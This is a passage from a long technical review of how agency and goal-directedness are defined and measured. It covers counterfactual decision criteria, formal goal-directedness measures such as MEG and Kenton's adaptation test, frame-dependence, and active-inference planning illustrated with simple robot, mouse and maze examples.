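The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. If an inspector assigns people to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms learn these random-assignment averages, which are the same for every machine, so they do no better than choosing a machine at random.

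A gambler who always switched from the machine they were about to play to the other one would win 45% of the time. To discover this, the gambler has to ask what they would win on machine 2, given that they are about to play machine 1. Bareinboim and colleagues call the resulting rule the regret decision criterion. It chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in cases where the agent had the same inclination. To learn these payoffs, the agent stops just before acting, records what it was about to do, and then sometimes chooses at random.

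This is a counterfactual quantity in Pearl's classification, because it concerns one action in cases where the agent would naturally have taken another. But it doesn't require inferring anything from an outcome, since the agent has not acted yet. The agent can record its inclination as another observation, like the lights on the machine, and learn the best response by ordinary trial and error. Even a reactive policy can do this if it takes the inclination as an input.

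### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Many methods called "counterfactual" are interventional. Buesing and colleagues mention techniques for "counterfactual policy evaluation" that reweight logged episodes without inferring the noise behind them. Oberst and Sontag note that researchers often use the word when predicting the average effect of a treatment. In active inference, "counterfactual depth" means predicting the outcomes of plans that the system has not yet chosen. A rollout does the same thing, and this doesn't involve working out how a past case would have turned out differently.

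Buesing and colleagues show that two established algorithms without "counterfactual" in their names, guided policy search and stochastic value gradients, can be read as counterfactual methods. Both work out the noise behind real transitions and reuse it to evaluate changes to the policy.

### Does a planner need the third level?

To choose the action with the highest expected reward, an agent needs to know what each action would lead to, given everything it has observed so far. This is an interventional question. At the junction, each turn has the same value whether or not the prizes share a power supply, so a planner that cannot tell the two versions apart can still choose the best turn.

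Planning can resemble counterfactual reasoning because planners often have to learn from what just happened. Suppose power cuts last for days, and the robot found the left-hand door shut this morning. In the afternoon it should infer that the power is still off, consider turning right, and predict a reward of 10. These look like the three steps of a counterfactual, but the robot is predicting what will happen on a new visit. A planner for a partially observable environment reasons this way whenever it updates its belief about the hidden state.

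The wiring now matters to the robot's choices. If a separate coin controls the right-hand prize, turning right in the afternoon is worth only 6. But the robot can now also learn the wiring by trial and error, because right turns soon after a shut door will earn a reward of 10 nearly every time in one version and 6 on average in the other. More generally, if two causal models give the same probabilities for every sequence of actions and observations, every plan has the same expected reward in both, so any remaining counterfactual difference cannot affect which plan is best.

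So planning does not need the third level, though learning to plan well from limited experience can benefit from it. Counterfactuals also have uses outside planning. Pearl's example is a civil court, which has to decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's action. As a condition for being an agent, counterfactual reasoning would be too strict if the aim is to pick out systems that foresee and compare the results of their actions, since it would exclude a planner that does both perfectly but cannot say what its last mistake cost. (Researchers also use counterfactual questions to test whether a system is an agent, but there it is the researcher who has to answer them.)

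## When is behaviour goal-directed, and how is that measured?

The robot at the junction learned to turn left by training with a reward function, but this doesn't show whether its trained policy has a goal. The reward function is part of the training process, which used it to adjust the policy. If the rewards stop after training and the robot no longer learns, it will keep turning left.

Even if the robot has a goal, the rewards don't show which one. A robot heading for the higher average payoff and a robot heading for the left-hand room would have made the same turns throughout training, and would differ only after someone moved the prizes. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, faces this problem more generally. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent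 with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. So researchers need a further principle to decide when to attribute a goal, and four formal proposals use different ones.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. We can use the laws of physics to predict where a stone will fall, which Dennett calls the physical stance. A game-playing computer is easier to predict if we assume that it wants to win and will choose its moves accordingly, which he calls the intentional stance.

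In their formal version, a device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation consists of a utility function, which scores outcomes, and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

where each *M* is the weighted average probability of the observed actions under explanations of that kind.

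Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules that determined the next move from the last move and whatever was directly ahead. Each agent explanation gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons, with an unknown rate of mistakes. The table gives −ln *M*, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

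| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

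For the straight path, the difference makes "agent" over 900 times as probable as "device". The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals. Without goal-switching agents, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device explanation is more probable.

A system can score as an agent without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network of AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, plays Go at a high level even without tree search. Describing the network as a device requires listing a huge number of weights, while describing it as an agent takes only a short statement such as "it wants to win at Go".

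The result depends on how strongly we favour simple explanations. In the ideal version of the method, a description gets less weight the longer it is when written as a computer program. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent description has an equivalent device description that is only a fixed amount longer. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time. Everything might then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily.

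The junction is too simple for the method to determine whether the robot is an agent. Suppose the agent explanations include one goal for each side. A run of *n* left turns then has probability 1/(*n* + 1) under both kinds of explanation, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at 0.5 however long we watch. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the approach fails in such small settings and that it considers only what a system actually does. For example, it may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is then optimal for stopping the water.

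### Adapting when the consequences change

A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

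Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left once it learns of the change over repeated trials. It should also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slides the wrong way.

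An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's move to its position, and one from its position to the reward. Kenton and colleagues add a node for the mechanism behind each variable: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. They draw an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first, while holding the rest fixed, changes the second. If the mouse adapts, arrows run from the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese to the decision rule.

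Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for:

- Make the reward independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.
- Make the mouse's position independent of its move. If its decision rule still changed with the placement of the cheese, it would not be changing for the sake of the move's consequences, and the change would not count as evidence of a decision.

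Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals they serve under five assumptions. Two of these are quite demanding. Every agent has to choose optimally after every change, and the experimenters must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also produce false positives.

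The Q-learning robot passes the test if it keeps learning, because it eventually relearns and turns right when someone swaps the two sets of payoffs. If engineers freeze its table after training, it keeps turning left and fails. Kenton and colleagues accept this result and count the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces. A thermostat also fails, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

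This is more lenient than the psychologists' devaluation test, which allows no relearning. However, a recurrent network like the one from the two-step task could pass without retraining, since that network adapted with its weights fixed.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to prediction, but they produce a score instead of choosing between two categories. They call it maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a known utility function, the calculation has three steps:

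1. For every level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, this policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to exp(β*U*(*a*)), where *U*(*a*) is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 the choice is random, at large positive β the policy nearly always takes the best action, and at large negative β it nearly always takes the worst.
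2. Find the β whose policy best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all the options as equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG = max over β of E[ log πᵦ(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

where *n* is the number of options and the average E is over the system's own behaviour. If the system makes several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, with each side equally likely. If it always goes to the cheese, a very large β predicts its moves perfectly, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. This is log 2, the maximum for one choice between two options. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that flips a coin scores 0.

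A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance, which gives this mouse −0.69.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of functions and take the highest score. The class must not include functions of the system's own actions, or every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because some function would reward exactly the actions it takes. They tested the measure with both known and unknown utility functions on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Both scores fell towards 0 as they made a policy choose more of its moves at random.

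They then made the goal region larger and measured the optimal policy for each version of the task. The score for the true reward fell, because an easier task gives weaker evidence that success was deliberate. But the score with an unknown utility function stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

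MEG covers only the situations a system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour. But they point out that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires researchers to label the mechanisms by hand.

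### How many goals a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't involve finding the policy's particular goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy: drawing one at random, or drawing a random reward function and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is a ratio,

*G*(π) = *P*(π | random reward function) / *P*(π | random policy)

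For example, suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and in each it can stay or cross to the other. It has four possible policies, so each has probability 1/4 in a random draw. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the better room and stay there. "Go to A and stay" is therefore optimal half the time, as is "go to B and stay", and both score 2. The other two policies, staying in the starting room and crossing back and forth, are never optimal, so they score 0.

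In another version of the measure, only a few states or transitions have a reward. Xu and Rivera expect this to favour far-sighted policies, since a reward may be many steps away.

They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier assigns probability *c* that a policy came from a reward function, the score is *c*/(1 − *c*). They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Optimal policies tended to avoid those actions. Logistic regression did about as well as a neural network.

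These results show that optimisation leaves recognisable traces in small environments. It's less clear that behaviour with these traces is goal-directed. A robot whose goal was to keep still would score 0 in the two-room example, because the reward functions there depend only on which room the robot is in.

### Which measures require planning?

None of these four measures requires a system to plan. Three depend only on the actions a system takes in each situation, and a lookup table can store any such policy. Kenton's test requires a system to adapt, but not in any particular way. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A person puts on a coat when it gets cold, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. The post treats this speed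 of adaptation as one of several dimensions in which agency comes in degrees.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a more demanding one by the researcher Richard Ngo, who lists six traits of a goal-directed system:

- self-awareness, meaning that it understands itself as part of a world that its behaviour affects;
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action;
- consequentialism, or choosing between them by the value of their outcomes;
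- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, meaning that its parts work towards a single plan;
- flexibility, or changing its plans as circumstances change.

The utility-based robot at the junction plans and chooses by outcomes, but it has almost no scale because it looks only one turn ahead. Ngo's list describes the internal processes that produce behaviour, so a good policy alone doesn't satisfy it. Kenton and colleagues say that the systems Ngo describes are agentic in a much stronger sense than theirs need to be, and that each of his traits is open to interpretation. But they think their test can contribute to his account, because it separates the effects a system is trying to bring about from those it causes incidentally.

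The accounts also disagree about a simple case. Suppose engineers have frozen the Q-learning robot's table, and it turns left on every visit.

| Account | Result for the frozen robot | Is planning required? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Agent with probability 0.5 | No |
| Adaptation test | Not an agent, although its training process is one | No |
| MEG, using the robot's reward | 0.69, the maximum | No |
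| Ratio of sampling probabilities | 1, the same as for always turning right | No |
| Ngo's list | Lacks planning and flexibility | Yes |

The disagreement is partly harmless, because the measures test different things. MEG measures how well a goal predicts the robot's turns, while the adaptation test shows whether the robot would turn differently if the payoffs changed. But a high MEG score alone isn't enough to tell whether a system will pursue the same goal in a new environment.

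### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each measure also depends on how a researcher describes the system. Suppose the robot has a meter that shows whether the power is on, but it ignores the meter and always turns left. If the researcher leaves the meter out of the model, the robot scores 0.69. If the model includes it, a goal-directed robot should turn right whenever the power is off. The best prediction is then that the robot turns left on about 63% of visits with power and 26% without. This fits poorly, and the score falls to about 0.05, although the robot's behaviour is the same.

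Abel and colleagues argue that such dependence is unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, which has four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that to apply each condition, an observer must make a choice that the system does not determine. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

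- A person holding a stick may or may not count as a single system with the stick, depending on what the person is doing.
- What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense. But it never changes its rule, so in another sense it does not adapt.

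Kenton and colleagues illustrate the second point with an actor–critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed causal model of the system contains two agents: a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for high ratings from the critic. A coarser model contains one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate and state that finding an agent depends on the choice of variables.

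*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of a system. But a result can depend on a frame without being subjective. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, and people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the variables and interventions can run Kenton's test on the broken thermostat, and both will find that it doesn't adapt.

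Abel and colleagues leave open how to justify the choice of frame, and they have not yet defined frames or proved their claim formally. One option, which they derive from Dennett, is to prefer frames that help predict or explain the system. By that standard, attributing a goal to the broken thermostat is worthless, because "it is stuck at 20 degrees" predicts the same output.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples to MEG have a fairly direct answer. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random, and MEG gives both 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is then the highest possible score, so all behaviour in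 the maze is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence of goal-directedness, and this maze provides none. The same answer applies when every route leads into a black hole, because all moves then have the same utility and MEG is again 0.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability, since a system may pursue a goal that it is too weak to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a later proposal by Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system can do and then measure how fully it uses that ability. Everitt and colleagues applied this method to language models.

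Goal-directedness is even harder to measure when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. Game theory can model both mice, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which limits where researchers can apply the measure. As Rajcic and Søgaard accept, being unable to measure goal-directedness isn't evidence that it is absent.

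They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, since different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal measures in general. Bush and colleagues, for example, decoded a Sokoban network's plans from its activity instead of its weights, and supported their findings with interventions.

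The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or any food, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, for example by putting a different food in the same place, but a more specific description always remains untested. A measure can therefore show which of several proposed goals best predicts the mouse's behaviour, but not that the list of proposals was complete.

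## Why is a latent variable for the policy taken to mark an agent?

MEG and similar measures start from a researcher's model of a system. Active inference researchers instead look at whether the system's own model of the world includes what the system is about to do. A robot could track the power supply and its own position without representing its next turn as uncertain. Several papers in this field connect agency with a model that contains the system's plan, which they call its "policy", as a latent variable, a quantity the system does not observe and has to infer.

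### Treating the plan as unknown

The idea comes from planning as inference, for which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, cite Attias (2003) and Botvinick and Toussaint (2012). The planner has a joint probability model of its plan π, the hidden states *s* and its observations *o*:

*P*(*o*, *s*, π) = *P*(π) *P*(*s* | π) *P*(*o* | *s*)

At the junction, π is the turn, *s* is the robot's position and the state of the power, and *o* is the reward the robot collects. The model predicts a plan's results. To plan, the robot assumes a good result and works backwards to the plan that probably led to it.

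Suppose the robot starts by giving left and right turns a probability of one half each, then assumes that it will collect 10. Left leads to 10 with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of left to 0.8. The robot is reasoning from a result to its cause, although the result hasn't happened yet.

If the robot assumes a reward of exactly 10, it treats a reward of 5 as no better than nothing. To take every reward into account, it can weight each plan by the exponential of half its expected reward. Left gets a weight of e⁴ = 54.6 and right gets e³ = 20.1, so the probability of left is 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1) = 0.73. If the left-hand prize drops to 2, the expected reward for left is 1.6, its weight is e⁰·⁸ = 2.2, and its probability falls to 0.10. The robot can make this change without any new trips, so it passes the devaluation test.

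The factor of one half determines how strongly reward affects the result. With a factor of 1, the probability of turning left would be 0.88 with the original prizes, and with a factor of 0 the two turns would be equally probable. MacDermott and colleagues use the same formula for a single decision, but to predict a system from outside, whereas here it is part of the robot's own reasoning. The robot doesn't have to act at random. In their simulations, Friston and colleagues always chose the most probable action.

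### Risk and ambiguity

Active inference adds a particular way of scoring plans. It starts from surprise, −ln *P*(*o*), which is large when the model gave an observation a low probability. An open door on the left has a surprise of 0.22 for the robot, and a shut one 1.61. In a large model, calculating surprise exactly would mean summing over every possible hidden state, so the system works with an upper bound on it, the variational free energy:

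*F* = KL(belief, exact posterior) − ln *P*(*o*)

The first term measures how far the system's belief about the hidden states is from the one Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so *F* is never lower than the surprise. Perception reduces *F* by improving the belief.

A plan concerns observations that the system has not made yet, so the system predicts them and computes an expected free energy, *G*. A common form is

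*G*(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence between the plan's predicted outcomes and the outcomes the system prefers. Its preferences are represented as probabilities, as if it expected good outcomes to happen. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the system would observe, given the true state.

Suppose the robot's preferred probabilities are proportional to the exponential of half the reward. They are then 0.918 for a reward of 10, 0.075 for 5 and 0.006 for 0. Whether the power is on or off determines the payoff of each turn, so there is no ambiguity.

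| Turn | Predicted rewards | Risk | Ambiguity | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 (0.8) or 0 (0.2) | 0.58 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Right | 5 (0.8) or 10 (0.2) | 1.58 | 0 | 0.27 |

The plan's probability is proportional to exp(−*G*), and the result is the same as before. But risk doesn't always rank plans by expected reward. Suppose a third corridor always gives a reward of 8, which is also the expected reward of the left-hand corridor. The third corridor's risk is 0.50 higher, because the robot tries to match a whole distribution of outcomes and gives some credit for variety. We can also describe this credit as a reward for information, since the robot learns whether the power is on only if it turns left.

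Ambiguity matters when observations are unreliable. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors, each with a lamp that is lit half the time. One lamp shows whether it is day or night outside, which the robot doesn't know, and the other flickers at random. The robot predicts "lit" and "unlit" with equal probability in both corridors, so the lamps do not affect the comparison of risks. But the flickering lamp adds an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, because its reading is uncertain even given the true state of the world. Other things being equal, the robot therefore prefers the corridor with the lamp it can learn from. Friston and colleagues show that removing the information terms leaves expected utility, which is roughly what reinforcement learning maximises.

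The full probability of a plan also depends on the past:

*Q*(π) ∝ exp(−*E*(π) − *F*(π) − *G*(π))

*E* stands for habits or context, and *F* measures how well the plan explains what the system has observed so far. Suppose the robot has set off but gets no signal from its wheels. It sees a blue wall, which it expects with probability 0.9 in the left corridor and 0.2 in the right. The odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of left become about 12 to 1, so the probability that it is following the left-hand plan rises from 0.73 to 0.92. The robot infers which plan it is following in the same way as it infers the state of the power.

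### Planning over future beliefs

Most earlier active-inference models assign a probability to each of a small number of fixed action sequences. Such a sequence can't respond to what the system finds out along the way. Suppose the robot can read a power meter before it turns. "Read the meter, then turn left" has an expected reward of 8, and "read the meter, then turn right" has 6, so reading the meter seems to add nothing. The credit for information doesn't favor reading the meter either, because the turn itself would reveal the state of the power.

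Sophisticated inference, introduced in the 2020 paper of that name, replaces the single variable for the whole sequence with a variable for the action at each step. The robot imagines each possible reading, works out what it would then believe, and scores its next action under that belief. It would turn left after reading "on" and right after reading "off". Both give 10, so reading the meter is worth 10 instead of 8. The expected free energy of an action is therefore its own risk and ambiguity plus the average expected free energy of the actions that would follow. This recursion resembles the Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming, but it runs over beliefs instead of states.

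The number of branches grows quickly with depth, so Friston and colleagues stop searching along any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below 1/16.

The method was tested on a simulated rat in a T-maze. One upper arm contained a reward and the other a shock, and a cue in the lower arm identified the rewarded arm with 95% reliability. The rat made two moves per trial for 32 trials, and after the first few trials the reward was always on the left. A rat that planned two moves ahead kept consulting the cue until trial 16 and then went straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less certain what to do, but it switched sooner, at trial 10. It had gone to the cue because the cue was informative, without foreseeing that it would use the information.

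The difference mattered when Friston and colleagues made the cue slightly unpleasant. The rat with the longer horizon still used it, while the other rat stayed at the starting point and never learned where the reward was. In a separate 8 × 8 maze, rats that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier close to the target. A rat that planned four moves ahead moved away from the target where necessary and took the shortest path.

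These results show the value of looking further ahead and of predicting one's own future beliefs, but neither is specific to active inference. Another rat in the paper considered only expected reward and sometimes stayed at the starting point, but it looked just one move ahead. A reward-maximising planner that looked two moves ahead and updated its beliefs would visit the cue too. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning also plans over future beliefs. They argue that active inference differs in its objective, because expected free energy makes a system seek information beyond what its task requires.

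### From an unknown plan to an agent

The argument that a latent plan marks an agent has four steps:

1. A reactive policy contains no variable for what the system might do, so it can't ask what would happen under one action and then under another.
2. If a system's model does contain such a variable, the system has to give each possible plan a probability.
3. Before the system acts, its observations usually don't settle which plan it will follow. It has to judge the plans by what they would lead to, which means predicting the outcomes of each one and comparing them with the outcomes it prefers.
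4. A system that does this has foresight, compares alternatives and pursues something. These are the features that are supposed to separate agents from systems that merely react.

The first step needs some care with Q-learning, because the robot does compare its stored scores for left and right. It considers alternative actions, but it does not represent the alternative futures they could lead to.

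The third step depends on how the system computes the probabilities. If we removed *G* from the formula for *Q*(π), the robot could still infer its plan from habit and from the colour of the walls, without predicting anything about the future. So the argument requires a plan variable whose probability depends on expected consequences. (Whether even this is necessary or sufficient for agency is a matter of dispute.)

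### Reactive, "sentient" and intentional behaviour

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) draw a "bright line" between kinds of behaviour based on whether predicted consequences are present.

| Kind of behaviour | What the choice depends on | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The present state, through a reflex, a set point or a lookup | A thermostat, Q-learning |
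| "Sentient" | Predicted observations under each plan, scored by *G* | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | The same, plus a penalty *H* on actions that lead away from an intended state | Perhaps mammals |

"Sentient" is a technical term here for planning based on the sensory consequences of actions. Friston and colleagues leave open whether their account could ever cover subjective experience.

They class Q-learning as reactive because it does not infer a plan. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, belongs in the same group. They also class KL control as reactive because it assumes the present state is known with certainty, even though it chooses the action whose anticipated states are closest to the preferred ones. This makes the distinction less clear, because their own definition of reactive behaviour excludes anticipating the sensory consequences of actions.

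The three kinds do not include a separate one for model-based reinforcement learning. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that it simulates possible futures, so a planner like MuZero seems to belong with their "sentient" systems, at least if predicting consequences is what distinguishes those systems.

A "sentient" system prefers certain observations, such as a reward of 10, while an intentional system aims for a particular hidden state, such as being in the left-hand room with the door open. The intentional system works out how to get there by backward induction, starting from the goal. Suppose a robot in room A intends to reach room D. Doors lead from A to B and to a storeroom, from B to C, and from C to D.

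1. The robot marks D, and then C, from which D is one move away.
2. It marks B, which is two moves away, and then A, which is three. A is its own room, so it stops.
3. Its next room must be no more than two moves from D. B qualifies and the storeroom doesn't, so the penalty *H* makes the storeroom very improbable.

The robot now has to look only one move ahead, even if the goal is far away. This takes little computation because the robot only records whether a move is possible, not how probable it is. But the method works only if the robot knows fairly precisely which moves are possible and which state it is aiming for. Friston and colleagues therefore say that a baby could not act intentionally in their sense, because it has no precise model of hidden states.

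### Pong and the Tower of Hanoi

The simulations started from an experiment on neurons grown in a dish. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, reported that the neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. They called this behaviour "sentient", a word other scientists objected to. Nobody knows what cultured neurons find rewarding, so the experimenters did not use a reward. Instead, when the paddle missed the ball, they sent the neurons unpredictable noise or restarted the game unpredictably.

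Friston and colleagues simulated this with a ball bouncing around a 5 × 6 grid. The player had 30 on–off sensors and could move the paddle left, move it right or leave it still. Its model contained 40 hidden states that followed one another in a loop. At first the model didn't specify what sensory input went with each state, or that the player controlled the paddle. After every miss, the player's sensors received random input.

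The player gradually learned that observations were unpredictable after a miss. Plans that led to these highly ambiguous states had a high expected free energy, so the player began to avoid them by hitting the ball. Within 512 time steps, equivalent to about two minutes of play, it produced rallies of up to 7 hits, roughly similar to the neurons' short rallies. Friston and colleagues had given it neither a reward nor an instruction to play.

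Friston and colleagues then changed the grid to 8 × 4, so the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner. The player had to start moving well before the ball arrived, but it looked only one step ahead, and its rallies fell to between 1 and 4 hits. When they specified the states in which the paddle hits the ball as intended states, the player managed rallies of 4 to 6 hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes. They suggest that the cultured neurons, which never played this well, were "sentient" but not intentional.

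The other main test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four coloured balls between three towers until the balls match a target arrangement. The balls can be arranged in 360 ways. Two simulated players, which had already learned how the moves work, attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves for each problem.

| Player | How the experimenters specified the target | Problems solved |
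|---|---|---|
| Without backward induction | As preferred observations | Only those that need four moves or fewer |
| With backward induction | As an intended state | All 100 |

Both players looked one move ahead. The player without backward induction favoured arrangements that looked more like the target, which worked if the solution was short. Longer problems often require a move that makes the arrangement look less like the target, and this player could not tell that such a move would help. The player with backward induction could count back up to 64 moves from the target within milliseconds.

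These comparisons show that backward induction helps a player with a short horizon, but it's less clear that they show two different kinds of behaviour. The players differed both in how the experimenters had specified the goal and in how far ahead they could effectively plan. A player that searched eight moves ahead might have solved many of the longer problems while still aiming only for preferred observations, much as the rat in the 2020 paper got around the barrier once its horizon was long enough.

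Friston and colleagues also claim to show that reinforcement learning can explain neither "sentient" nor intentional behaviour, but they compare active-inference players only with each other and report no reinforcement-learning baseline for any task. They base the claim on their definitions and on the fact that the simulated players received no reward, which shows that the behaviour can arise without a reward signal. To find out whether reinforcement learning could produce it too, someone would have to train a model-free learner and a model-based planner on the same games, for example with a penalty for unpredictable input. The planner would be especially useful because backward induction comes from dynamic programming, which reinforcement learning also uses.

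### Systems that infer their own actions

Another paper approaches the latent variable from physics. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use "particle" for anything with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, from a small object to an animal. They divide the world into four groups of states:

- external states, outside the particle;
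- sensory states, through which the outside affects the particle;
- active states, through which the particle affects the outside;
- internal states, which the boundary shields from the outside.

In an ordinary particle that acts, the active states can influence the internal states directly. In a "strange" particle they can't, so an action affects the internal states only through the senses. The robot that set off without a signal from its wheels was in this position. Its controller had sent a command, but had to work out from the blue wall which way the robot was going. A strange particle's own actions are among the hidden causes of what it senses, so its beliefs have to cover those actions as well as the rest of the world. The formal definition also requires that random disturbances to the particle are negligible.

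Friston and colleagues say that this gives strange particles an apparent autonomy or agency. An ordinary particle can keep its sensations close to what it expects, as a thermostat does. A strange particle has expectations about its own actions, which favour those with a low expected free energy. Friston and colleagues describe this as a move from control as inference to planning as inference.

They say only that strange particles "look as if" they infer their actions. The mathematics describes how internal states change in step with the outside world, and we can read this as inference without assuming that anything inside the particle performs a calculation. A strange particle also doesn't have to know that it is acting. In their example, someone watching a fish sees it search for food, but the fish's model may contain only the belief that it moves through the water in a way that happens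 to bring food to its mouth. Its muscles then make this belief come true.

Friston and colleagues suggest that a further kind of particle could recognise itself as the cause of its actions. It would need a deeper model that includes beliefs about how certain its own beliefs are, which would make it metacognitive. This is a stronger requirement than inferring an action.

A strange particle doesn't necessarily plan, in the sense of comparing alternatives. Friston and colleagues deliberately leave open how far ahead such a particle looks, and say that one with a short horizon may respond more or less by reflex. They simulate two systems that infer their own actions, but only the second compares what different actions would bring. The first is an arm that produces something like handwriting. Its model predicts that a series of points will attract its finger one after another, and the arm moves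 to fulfil those predictions. The equations for this sequence are built in, so the arm doesn't have to compare possible movements. The second is a viewer that chooses where to look to find out whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated. Before each of eight eye movements, it scores the possible places by how much it expects to learn there.

### Counterfactual cognisers

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use this comparison to distinguish cognition from other ways of adapting to an environment. If any flexible response to the environment counted as cognition, even bacteria would be cognitive. So they describe three imaginary creatures loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*.

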